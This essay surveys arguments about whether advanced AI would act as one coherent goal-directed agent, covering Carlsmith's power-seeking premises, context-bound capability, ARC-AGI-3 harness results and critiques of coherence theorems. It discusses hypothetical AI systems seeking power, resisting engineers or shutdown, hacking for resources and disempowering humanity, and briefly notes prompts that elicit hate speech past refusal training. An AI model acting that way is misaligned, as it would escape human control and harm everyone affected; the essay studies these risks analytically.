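# Context-bound capability and the coherent-agent assumption in AI risk arguments

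## The risk argument and the doubt about its agent

The coherent-agent assumption is that an advanced AI system would act as one agent, pursuing a single set of goals in every situation. Many arguments that AI could permanently disempower humanity rely on it, some throughout and some only at particular steps. Critics doubt it because today's systems often don't seem to behave this way. A language model can handle a problem well in one setting and badly in another, and its priorities can shift when its instructions give it a new role. How much this doubt should lower estimates of the risk depends on the argument and on which of several meanings of "coherent" is intended.

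### Agents, goals and language models

In this literature, an agent is a system that steers towards certain outcomes, and those outcomes are its goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguish steering from mere motion in *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A rock rolling downhill is not steering, but an object that kept changing course around ravines to reach the bottom would be behaving as if it "wanted" to be lower. A thermostat is one of the simplest devices that behaves in a similar way. When Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Chapter 3* that an AI wants something, they mean that it reliably steers the world towards some sort of outcome, adapting as circumstances change, and not that it has feelings.

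*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report Joe Carlsmith wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, sets a higher bar, which he calls agentic planning. The system must make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. MuZero, a program that learns how a game works and uses what it learns to plan its moves, meets this standard, but a thermostat does not. Writing an excellent business plan on request is not enough for a language model to meet it, since the model may not have written the plan to advance any objective of its own.

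Decision theorists describe goals more exactly with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For each available action, an expected-utility maximiser multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a traveller gives 10 to arriving on time, 4 to arriving late and 0 to not arriving. A slow train that is certain to arrive late scores 4. A flight with a 60% chance of arriving on time and a 40% chance of cancellation scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so a traveller who maximises expected utility takes the flight. A coherent agent is a system whose choices in all situations fit one stable set of preferences, and an expected-utility maximiser with a fixed utility function is the standard example.

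A language model contains nothing that obviously corresponds to a utility function. It is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. These probabilities depend partly on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed after release. They also depend on the context, which is everything the model receives when it acts, including its instructions, the conversation so far, the tools it can call and the role it has been assigned. One set of weights can serve many conversations at once, each with its own context. Software usually picks the next piece of text at random according to the computed probabilities, so the same weights and context can produce different answers on different attempts.

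Developers first train a model to predict existing text. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant or an agent, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers choose the scores, but they do not write a goal into the weights. *The Problem*, MIRI's summary of its case, describes modern AIs as "grown", not designed. The resulting goal may not be the one the developers intended. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that learns to get out of mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. It may have learned to look for exits or to look for green arrows, but its training scores would be the same either way, and the difference would show only in a maze with the arrow in the wrong place.

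### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns the years up to 2070. Each premise is conditional on the ones before it. The labels come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), by the philosopher David Thorstad.

1. Possibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power (scientific research, hacking, persuasion, military or business strategy), that plan in pursuit of objectives, and that understand what gaining power over humans would lead to.
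2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment Difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways on any input they would meet in use than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Power-Seeking: some deployed systems meet inputs on which they do seek power, with high impact. Carlsmith's rough benchmark is more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
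5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking scales, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

In April 2021 Carlsmith assigned a probability of about 65% to the first premise and about 5% to all the premises being true. By May 2022 he had raised the 5% estimate to more than 10%.

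Carlsmith says explicitly that his planners need not maximise expected utility, plan in all circumstances, or have the same objectives across circumstances. Misalignment in his account is also relative to inputs. One of his examples is the controller of an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but in certain storms it supplies only one because of a problem with its objectives. The controller counts as misaligned even though it may behave well in nearly every context.

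Stability comes back in at Power-Seeking. That premise rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals favour the same means, such as survival and resources. The grid controller, as described so far, is not after power. It would be if it hacked into extra computers to work out better ways of routing electricity, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid. To predict behaviour like this, Carlsmith needs an inference of a particular form. Take some circumstance C. If the system would be planning in C in pursuit of a problematic objective, if power would serve that objective in C, and if its model of the world lets it recognise as much, then by default one should expect it to seek power in C. He names this part of the argument as one of the likeliest places for his concepts to mislead, because a loose sense of "planning" may not support the prediction.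 The goal does not have to be the same everywhere, but it does have to be present, and to govern what the system does, in the circumstances where power is within reach. Those are mostly circumstances that nobody has been able to test. (Thorstad, whose own critique takes another route, notes that many defences of instrumental convergence simply assume that AI systems are well modelled as having and optimising goals.)

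Disempowerment requires a system to stick to its plan over time, because taking and keeping control of a civilisation is presumably a long project. In a later essay, Carlsmith lists conditions for the standard kind of rogue behaviour. They include "adequate execution coherence", meaning that the system's later behaviour carries out its plan and does not undermine it, and a concern for consequences over a long enough period. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to profit from stolen computing power. Carlsmith thinks that existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions on agency and motivation. He is less sure about their incentives, meaning whether going rogue would look better to them, all things considered, than their best alternative.

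The remaining premises depend much less on stable goals. Incentives and Catastrophe hardly involve them, and Possibility requires planning, but the planning need not serve the same goals in every context.

### Three claims in the doubt

The doubt about the coherent agent combines three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that skills are context-bound, meaning that a system that shows a skill in some contexts fails in others that call for the same skill. The second is that preferences are context-bound, so that what a system favours depends on its instructions, its role or the conversation so far. The third is that capability is relational, meaning that what people call a model's ability belongs to the model together with its prompt, tools and users.

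Suppose a model that checks a company's invoices catches every false one in a spreadsheet but misses half of them when the same figures arrive in an email thread. It uses no other software in either case, and it always reports what it finds to the finance office. Its skill varies with context while its preferences do not, and there is no reason to credit the skill to anything besides the model.

Suppose instead that it catches every false invoice in any format, again unaided, but reports them only when its instructions call it an auditor. When they call it the sales director's assistant, it doesn't report them. Its preferences then vary with its instructions while its skill stays constant.

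Or suppose the developer ships the model everywhere with the same accounting program, which does the arithmetic. The results are equally good in every office, and the model reports them the same way whatever its role. Skill and preferences are both stable, but the skill belongs to the model and the program together.

The three claims challenge different parts of Carlsmith's argument. If skills are context-bound, a system that excels at research may still be inept at the many other things a takeover would involve, which bears on Possibility and Disempowerment. Context-bound preferences bear most directly on Power-Seeking. Carlsmith already allows for relational capability. He imagines automating a chief executive's strategic work with several separate systems: one predicts a plan's effect on long-term earnings, another generates plans that the predictor rates highly, another estimates whether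 human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and another breaks the plan into sub-tasks. None of them is trying to run the company, but together they plan strategically. So even if capability is relational, there may still be an agent to worry about, made up of several systems.

### Four things called coherence

The word "coherence" causes at least as much trouble, since writers use it for four different properties.

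In decision theory it means obeying the axioms of expected-utility theory. One of these rules out preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page by a research group that studies the future of AI, coherence arguments hold that an entity whose preferences break the axioms is liable to lose things it values. The page adds that this does not mean advanced AI must obey the axioms, or must be goal-directed, though it does suggest some pressure in that direction. (The results that people cite here are the coherence theorems.)

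Cross-context coherence means having the same goals and preferences in different contexts, and a system can obey every axiom without it. For example, a robot that prefers caution on weekdays and recklessness at weekends may break no axiom, though few people would say it has one stable goal. Katja Grace, also writing for AI Impacts, points out that with enough freedom in what counts as a preference, any behaviour might conceivably be what a creature wants. She contrasts this with the intuitive idea of a goal-directed thing, which behaves similarly across situations and accumulates resources.

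A third property, within-task coherence, is keeping many steps directed at one goal until the task is complete. MIRI's example of goal-oriented behaviour is the chess program Stockfish, which never goes easy on an opponent and changes its plans as soon as a move upsets them. This is a nearly pure case of within-task coherence, but Stockfish has only one task, so its persistence is not evidence about what a more general system would favour from one task to the next.

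Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between its attempts at the same question. If a model gives the same wrong answer twenty times out of twenty, its error is systematic, and if its answers scatter, some of the error is noise. A system can have zero error-incoherence without having goals, as a pocket calculator with a faulty key does.

Experiments on AI systems often bear on only one of these properties, and it is easy to mistake a result about one for evidence about another. According to a reply to the essay *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, the essay makes this kind of mistake. Suppose an AI "wants" something only in the sense that, when a user prompts it to get X, it proposes good strategies for getting X and adapts them to obstacles. Then a user can change what it wants by changing the prompt, whereas arguments about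 AI risk depend heavily on people being unable to control what the AI wants. In the terms above, the reply's position is that such an AI has within-task coherence but need not have cross-context coherence.

### Who holds which view

Yudkowsky and Soares are the best-known defenders of the coherent-agent picture. MIRI holds that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect companies that push AI towards harder problems to end up with systems that are more driven, whether or not they intend to. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* they suggest that curing ageing would require a dogged and strategic AI.

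Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable system to keep returning to its targets whatever gets in the way, but they do not expect those targets to form a single tidy goal. They point out that evolution gave humans separate desires for hot meals and sharper axes rather than a single overriding desire for descendants. Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* links their book to the concern that training will produce a "complex tangle" of inhuman drives.

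Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is among the sceptics. In a January 2026 essay, which commenters on *On the Adolescence of Technology* quote, he rejects the assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He writes that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex, with many humanlike motivations or personas (characters that the model enacts). The commenters disagree about whether he is attacking a straw man. As a description of Yudkowsky and Soares's view, "single" and "narrow" seem unfair, but "coherent" is closer to what they believe. Amodei does not conclude that the danger is small. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) presents the essay as a warning, though Kahn values it more for its remedies. Some other sceptics go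 further and expect values to remain context-dependent even in systems much more capable than humans.

Another position attributes coherence to the task, or to the process that carries it out. A job with thousands of steps across many fields succeeds only if something keeps the steps directed at one goal. On this view, a single run of a model, or a model together with its tools, may do this, while the weights remain a collection of habits that different contexts bring out. Someone who holds this view can agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how a system will behave in the middle of a long task but disagree about what the same weights would do in the next one.

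## What it means for a capability to depend on context

Whether a failure in one context counts against a model's ability depends on what having an ability requires. Philosophers have debated this for more than a century, mostly with people in mind, and several of their distinctions also apply to language models.

### Abilities in people

People keep abilities they are not using and sometimes cannot use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) compares two equally well-trained tennis players. One is at the service line with a racquet and a ball. Nothing prevents her from serving, so she has the specific ability to serve. The other is miles from any court and has no racquet. She lacks the specific ability but still has the general ability, because she has learned to serve and has done it many times.

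A general ability requires more than a single success. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, borrows the example of a typist who says she can type sixty words a minute. She doesn't just mean that she once reached that speed by a fluke. For her claim to be true, she has to succeed across a range of situations, though that range can be small. A tennis player who can serve only in still air on a well-kept court still has a general ability, but a local one.

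Philosophers also distinguish narrow abilities, which depend only on someone's internal make-up, from wide abilities, which also depend on the surroundings. Exact duplicates therefore share all their narrow abilities. Two copies of the same weights are about as close to exact duplicates as possible, so they have the same narrow abilities whatever software surrounds them, though their wide abilities can differ greatly.

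The best-known theory of ability is a simple conditional: a person can do something if she would do it if she tried.

### When a language model "tries"

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt this theory to AI. They propose, roughly, that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". Later work on evaluation, including *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) and *Just aware enough* (2026), draws on their definition.

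They use "the model" to mean the weights and the architecture. They count everything else as background conditions, including the prompt, the method of picking each piece of text and any content filter. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly treats access to a calculator as an enhancement that leaves the underlying model unchanged. Their full definition is that a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across many instances of X whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at X.

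The definition requires only some set of conditions because a failure may have little to do with the skill in question. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries and doesn't lose that ability when the lighting is bad. Models can fail for similar reasons. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that a model may receive the word "strawberry" as the chunks "str", "aw" and "berry". If it then fails a question about the letters, the problem is closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning.

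The clause about trying addresses the opposite mistake of crediting a model with a skill because it got the right answers. Kevin might sort the vases correctly because he memorised these particular ones, or because the forgeries happen to be more battered. A model instructed to print 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without doing the addition.

To find out whether a model was trying, an evaluator changes the input and watches the output. The output should change when the change matters to the task, and stay the same when it doesn't. If "23 + 34" becomes "24 + 34", a model that is adding will answer 58 instead of 57, and if it becomes "the sum of 23 and 34", the model will still answer 57. The model with instructions to print 57 prints it in both cases, so it was not trying to add. A model that is trying in this sense can still get its sums wrong. The evaluator discards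 the outputs that fail the test and counts successes among the rest. If only a few outputs remain, the evaluator learns little about the wider task. Harding and Sharadin also accept that behaviour alone may fit several explanations, and that evaluators may need to look inside the model.

This is useful for comparing models, because the same prompt may hamper one model more than another. Harding and Sharadin recommend finding the conditions in which each model does best. The clause about trying keeps an evaluator from cheating by putting the answer in the prompt. That success doesn't count, because the model copied the answer instead of solving the problem.

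Harding and Sharadin's account also separates ability from propensity. Post-training can make a model refuse nearly every request for hate speech, yet a cleverly written prompt may still get it to produce some. On this account, the model has kept the ability but tries less often. The account runs into difficulty if post-training works so well that no prompt gets the model to try. Most people would then say the model has lost the ability, although it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether that conditional has a definite truth value.

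This notion of trying applies to one output at a time and requires no lasting goal, and Harding and Sharadin leave open whether models are agents at all. This matters for arguments about risk because it means a model could have many dangerous capabilities, in their sense, without being coherent across contexts.

### One model with two setups

ARC-AGI-3 provides an unusually clear example. François Chollet (2026) introduced this benchmark as a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal and the rules. A language model plays through a harness, the software that passes it each screen and sends its moves to the game.

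ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows long. Scores reflect how few moves a player needs compared with people, not simply the share of games solved. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The gap was much wider at the low reasoning setting, where Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, but again only with the adapter.

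In the specific sense of ability, Astra with the adapter can play these games as economically as people do, but with the Standard harness it often can't. In the general sense, it can do so with either harness, just as the tennis player without a racquet can serve. Harding and Sharadin's analysis also implies that Astra has the capability with either harness, since one favourable set of conditions is enough, provided that its moves really are attempts to work out the game and win it. The choice of harness changes Astra's wide ability but not its narrow ability. Someone who holds that capability is relational would say that 99.9% belongs to Astra with the adapter and 62.7% to Astra with the Standard harness, and that there is no further fact about what Astra can do by itself.

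That last position describes the scores accurately, but it explains differences between models less well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% with ARC Prize's own harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the same kind of minimal setup. The harness can hardly explain differences that large, so much of the difference must come from the models.

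GPT-5.6 Sol also shows how hard it can be to say where a model ends. On the public games, it scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI switched on two memory settings. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored 95.35% with the same model. Their harness makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against the moves so far, and plan inside it. The memory settings resemble better lighting for Kevin, but the harness is closer to teaching him a method. Harding and Sharadin suggest that very complex surrounding software may amount to a new model, and that where to draw the boundary is largely a matter of convention. If that is right, we can't tell from their definition alone whether Sol had the capability all along or Zeng and colleagues built a new system that has it.

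### Skill and the efficiency of learning

Chollet instead distinguishes skill at a task from intelligence, which he defines as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A system is more efficient if it can learn a wider range of tasks, if those tasks differ more from what it has met before, and if it needs less built-in knowledge and practice to learn them. A chess program can have great skill and very little intelligence in this sense, if its programmers supplied the skill or it took millions of practice games to learn.

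The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% in a known environment and 0% in an unfamiliar one. The people who wrote the harness had presumably done much of the learning. According to The Decoder, Chollet thinks a truly general system should be able to handle any new task that ordinary people can handle unaided, without special prompts.

Astra's result is harder to dismiss in this way, because the adapter provides memory but no hints about particular games. With the adapter and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Six months earlier, when Chollet's paper appeared, frontier systems were scoring below 1%. ARC Prize does not conclude that Astra is a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most situations outside them lack.

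Chollet's distinction weakens one of the more comforting inferences from uneven skills. A system might be inept today at most of what a takeover would involve and still be dangerous, if it could learn those things quickly once it needed them. Context-bound skill is reassuring only if learning is slow or context-bound as well. (How far skill at one task goes with skill at another is a matter for measurement.)

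### From relational capability to "no agent"

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is something people ascribe to others in social life, rather than a property of an individual system, and that this ascription can vary with the observer and the legal setting. They describe agency along two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to accomplish something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means being open to praise and blame, and having rights and duties to act.

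Several parties can share agency in this sense. Timaite and Castelle compare a person walking, a person driving, and a person at the wheel of a self-driving car that an outside company designed. Flexibility and accountability are distributed differently in each case, which is why people argue about who is accountable for a self-driving car's accidents. Timaite and Castelle therefore reject talk of AI models with "increasing agency". They add that such talk helps companies that want to shift blame onto their products.

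The claim that capability is relational doesn't establish their conclusion about agency. A model may be able to do very little without its prompt, tools and users, but it doesn't follow that there is no unified agent to worry about. By the same reasoning, most people wouldn't be unified agents either. A burglar who can't open a safe without a drill is still one agent with one plan, because the same aims govern what he does with the drill, the getaway car and the floor plan. Getting from relational capability to "no unified agent" requires the separate claim that preferences are context-bound, meaning that the aims change with the tools.

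The argument also leaves out agents made up of several parts, such as Carlsmith's automated chief executive. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was much better at learning over time and following coherent strategies when the harness kept its earlier reasoning. Sol did depend on its setup, but the setting that raised its score also made it more coherent within the task, so the whole system looked more like an agent.

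The best reply for the relational view is that the burglar has aims of his own, which he keeps when he puts down the drill. A language model's setup supplies its instructions, role and memory as well as its tools, so the model may have no aims that persist when the setup changes. Some of Timaite and Castelle's observations fit this reply. They suggest that blaming a present-day AI agent would have little effect, because the model does not go on learning, and they doubt that its later explanations are closely connected to its earlier outputs. If the reply is right, there are roughly as many agents as setups, most of them short-lived, and nothing joins them into a single adversary.

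This is a serious objection to the idea of one AI pursuing one goal across thousands of separate deployments. It assumes that training leaves no aims in the weights for every setup to inherit, which is an empirical question. Whether the agent is best identified with the weights, the conversation or the character is also empirical. The objection is much weaker against a single setup that runs for months with its own memory and tools. Carlsmith's argument requires a system that makes plans and understands what power would bring. Those abilities mostly fall under what Timaite and Castelle call flexibility, and the system could do just as much damage even if nobody held it accountable.

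The relational view does point to a real source of safety, because people who control a model's setup can remove parts of it. It is unclear how long that safety will last. When ARC Prize ran Astra in another harness, with a sandbox for executing code, Astra wrote tools for each game, including search algorithms, planners and a system of persistent notes. ARC Prize counts those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, but Astra had made many of the tools itself.

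## What the coherence theorems prove

If an AI's aims changed with its setup, there might be no single adversary to fear. The coherence argument offers a reason to think a very capable system's aims would not change this way, since it would lose things it values if its preferences were inconsistent. The argument combines a theorem from the 1940s with stories about trades that go badly, and critics doubt that the two can be combined.

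### Four axioms and a utility function

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem, which concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries. A lottery lists possible outcomes with a probability for each, and an outcome that is certain counts as a lottery with one entry. The theorem assumes four axioms about these preferences.

1. Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y, or is indifferent between them.
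2. Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.
4. Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance p of Y (and otherwise Z), whatever Z is and however small p is, as long as it is above zero.

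An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them, meaning that the agent likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. A lottery that gives outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ has expected utility p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The earlier example of the traveller shows where such numbers can come from. We can assign 10 to the best outcome, arriving on time, and 0 to the worst, not arriving. These values are arbitrary, like the zero on a thermometer. The axioms guarantee that there is a gamble between those two outcomes that the traveller likes exactly as much as arriving late for certain. If that gamble offers a 40% chance of arriving on time and a 60% chance of not arriving, its expected utility is 4, so arriving late must also have a utility of 4. The function only summarises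 the traveller's preferences, and the traveller need never have calculated anything.

This theorem does not involve losses or exploitation. Philosophers who want to show that an agent ought to obey the axioms usually use money-pump arguments.

### A money pump

In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), an academic prefers contract A to contract B, B to C, and C to A. The academic starts with A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and a third $20 to exchange B for A. Each exchange looks like an improvement to the academic, but after all three the academic holds A again with $60 less, and the dean can repeat the offers.

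Someone with circular preferences can lose money even if nobody is trying to exploit them. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a page in an online encyclopedia, repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A person who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will keep paying for taxis from one city to the next.

Not everyone accepts that an agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited, or that being exploitable would make it irrational. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, sets those disputes aside and notes that the classic pump covers only cycles of strict preference. Suppose an agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between B and C, and between C and A. These preferences violate transitivity, but no cycle of trades would have the agent paying at every step. Mongin discusses an earlier attempt by Gustafsson to extend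 the argument to such preferences by replacing the three alternatives with lotteries. In the 2022 book, Gustafsson argues that money pumps can support every axiom of expected-utility theory.

### From avoiding losses to maximising utility

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would leave the agent better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none. The academic's trading is dominated, since refusing every offer would have left the academic with the same contract and $60 more. The argument about AI has two premises: an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its choices can be described as maximising expected utility, and sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies. It follows that the choices of sufficiently advanced AI can be described as maximising expected utility. People who accept this often predict that such an AI will gather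 resources and resist being shut down.

Omohundro defended the first premise in 2007, and Yudkowsky later wrote that a large family of coherence theorems supports it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems people cite in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) and found none that supports the premise.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short of the first premise |
|---|---|---|
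| The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | Preferences that obey certain axioms fit expected-utility maximisation | They don't mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that lose for certain | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that obey certain axioms behave like probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor losses |
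| The complete class theorem | A policy is undominated only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

The complete class theorem comes closest, but it connects dominated strategies to expected utility only for agents that already satisfy two of the axioms, completeness and transitivity. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks leaving out this condition is a harmless mistake. Thornley disagrees, because these axioms are a large part of what the argument aims to establish. Other critics said they used "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any theorem relevant to whether an agent is coherent. Thornley accepts this usage, since the first premise is unsupported either way.

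Thornley seems to be right on the narrow point. The remaining arguments are money pumps, whose conclusions depend on assumptions about how an agent handles a sequence of choices. These assumptions matter most in the case of completeness.

### Preferences with gaps

An agent can violate completeness even if it always chooses something when it has to, because it can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who was indifferent would take the egg if it came with an extra dollar. Many people would still be torn, which means they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent preferences that have gaps, because gaps violate completeness.

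There is a money pump for such agents too. The owner of the egg has no preference between the egg and the album, and so may swap the egg for the album. The owner also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, and so may swap again, ending up with the egg and a dollar less. But the owner's preferences didn't require either swap, whereas the academic with cyclic preferences acted on a strict preference every time.

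Thornley proposes that agents with gaps never choose an option that is strictly worse than one they turned down earlier. After giving up the egg, the owner can keep the album but can't accept the egg minus a dollar. The owner loses nothing by following this policy, because they did not prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

Thornley argues that the policy could never make an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent gave up A and now faces B and C. The policy would make it act against its preferences if it ruled out B as worse than A while the agent preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A. The agent would have given up A for a choice between two worse options, which an agent with foresight would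 not do.

Gustafsson has a stronger pump in which the agent's preferences do compel the loss. It relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still happen, not on options already gone. Thornley's policy violates this principle because it makes the agent's choices depend on what it has turned down. Separability may be attractive as a principle about rationality, but forecasting AI behavior requires the different claim that advanced systems will in fact ignore their past options, and a system that remembers them has a good reason not to. Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness, so much of the case for those axioms depends on it too.

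### Do agents have a reason to close the gaps?

The best reply to Thornley is John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). It accepts that gaps in an agent's preferences need not lead to certain losses, but argues that they still waste opportunities. Wentworth once defended incomplete preferences as harmless, and credits Soares with changing his mind.

Their example is a committee of two, John and David, who share a pizza and change its topping only when both prefer the new one. John rates mushroom 2, pepperoni 3 and anchovy 1, where higher is better. David rates mushroom 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. The committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John will therefore veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David will veto one from anchovy to pepperoni.

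Before any offers arrive, John and David can sign a contract under which John sometimes allows the first change and David sometimes allows the second, with the odds set so that their chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same. If the contract changes their chances of finishing with mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni from 30%, 40% and 30% to 20%, 40% and 40%, John's expected utility rises from 1.9 to 2.0 and David's from 2.1 to 2.2. A contract like this is available as long as the committee has gaps of this kind in its preferences, and once no gaps are left, a utility function can represent those preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps has a reason to bind itself to more complete preferences.

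Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch and list several weaknesses. One is that John and David ignore the future whenever they consider a pizza, but think carefully about it when they sign the contract. Another is that the two have to agree about which offers are likely. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this odd mix of short-sighted and far-sighted behavior could still arise if a designer or a training process set the preferences in advance.

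The disagreement is partly about how much to expect of a competent agent. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes a weak standard, under which nobody can pump money out of a system, from a strong one, under which the system takes every certain gain. A market of sensible traders may meet the weak standard without having a utility function.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) aims at the strong standard and concludes that Wentworth and Lorell are wrong. Under Petersen's rule, the agent compares whole plans instead of single trades. It may pick any currently acceptable plan that was not strictly worse, at an earlier point, than another currently acceptable plan. Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule and works backwards from the end of the sequence never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain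 about what will happen. The committee runs into trouble because it judges each trade by itself, with a veto.

One worry is that such an agent will gradually come to act as if it had complete preferences. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule brings this about at once, because the agent settles on a plan at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen answers with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it was free to go to the water instead. Petersen also proves a limit on how far the gaps in the agent's preferences can close when it meets options it didn't know about when it chose. The answer is convincing as a defence of gaps in principle, but it is less helpful to someone dealing with an agent that has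 already settled on a plan.

Adam Bales, in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), raises further doubts about both premises. Bales finds no money pump that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates continuity. In the closest case, the agent will pay a penny to avoid a terrible outcome however small the risk, which may be reasonable if the outcome is terrible enough.

Bales's case against the second premise is more practical. A weakness that nobody exploits does no harm, and organisations under heavy competition tolerate some. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then a board that decides by majority vote has cyclic preferences. Boards still vote. Removing every inconsistency would also take effort and computation that could go to something more useful, such as learning how financial markets work. And an AI with cyclic preferences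 that built a tidier successor would have to leave out a preference that it holds itself. Bales expects advanced systems to move towards expected-utility maximisation mainly in situations that are common or where exploitation is a real danger. (How strong that pressure is depends on training, and no theorem settles it.)

Thornley warns that, despite the objection, future systems might still maximise expected utility for other reasons, and that systems that do not could still be dangerous. Gaps in an AI's preferences are of practical interest because they might help with shutdown. An AI with no preference between being shut down and carrying on may have no reason to spend resources on influencing which happens. The coherence argument seemed to rule out such an agent, but the objection shows that it does not.

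### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah's own objection is that the conclusion of the argument would tell us very little even if the premises were true. Take any agent at all, and let h be the history of everything that has happened to it so far. Define a utility function over histories and actions:

U(h, a) = 1 if a is the action the agent would take after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that behaves as it actually does scores 1 at every step, and no other behaviour can score higher, so it maximises U. This is true of a chess program and of a robot that only twitches. It is also true of the academic in the dean's office, who might value a history in which the contracts went from A to C to B and back. Grace's example for AI Impacts is an airline that sells someone a round trip. The airline has taken the customer's money and left them where they started, but the customer wanted the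 trip.

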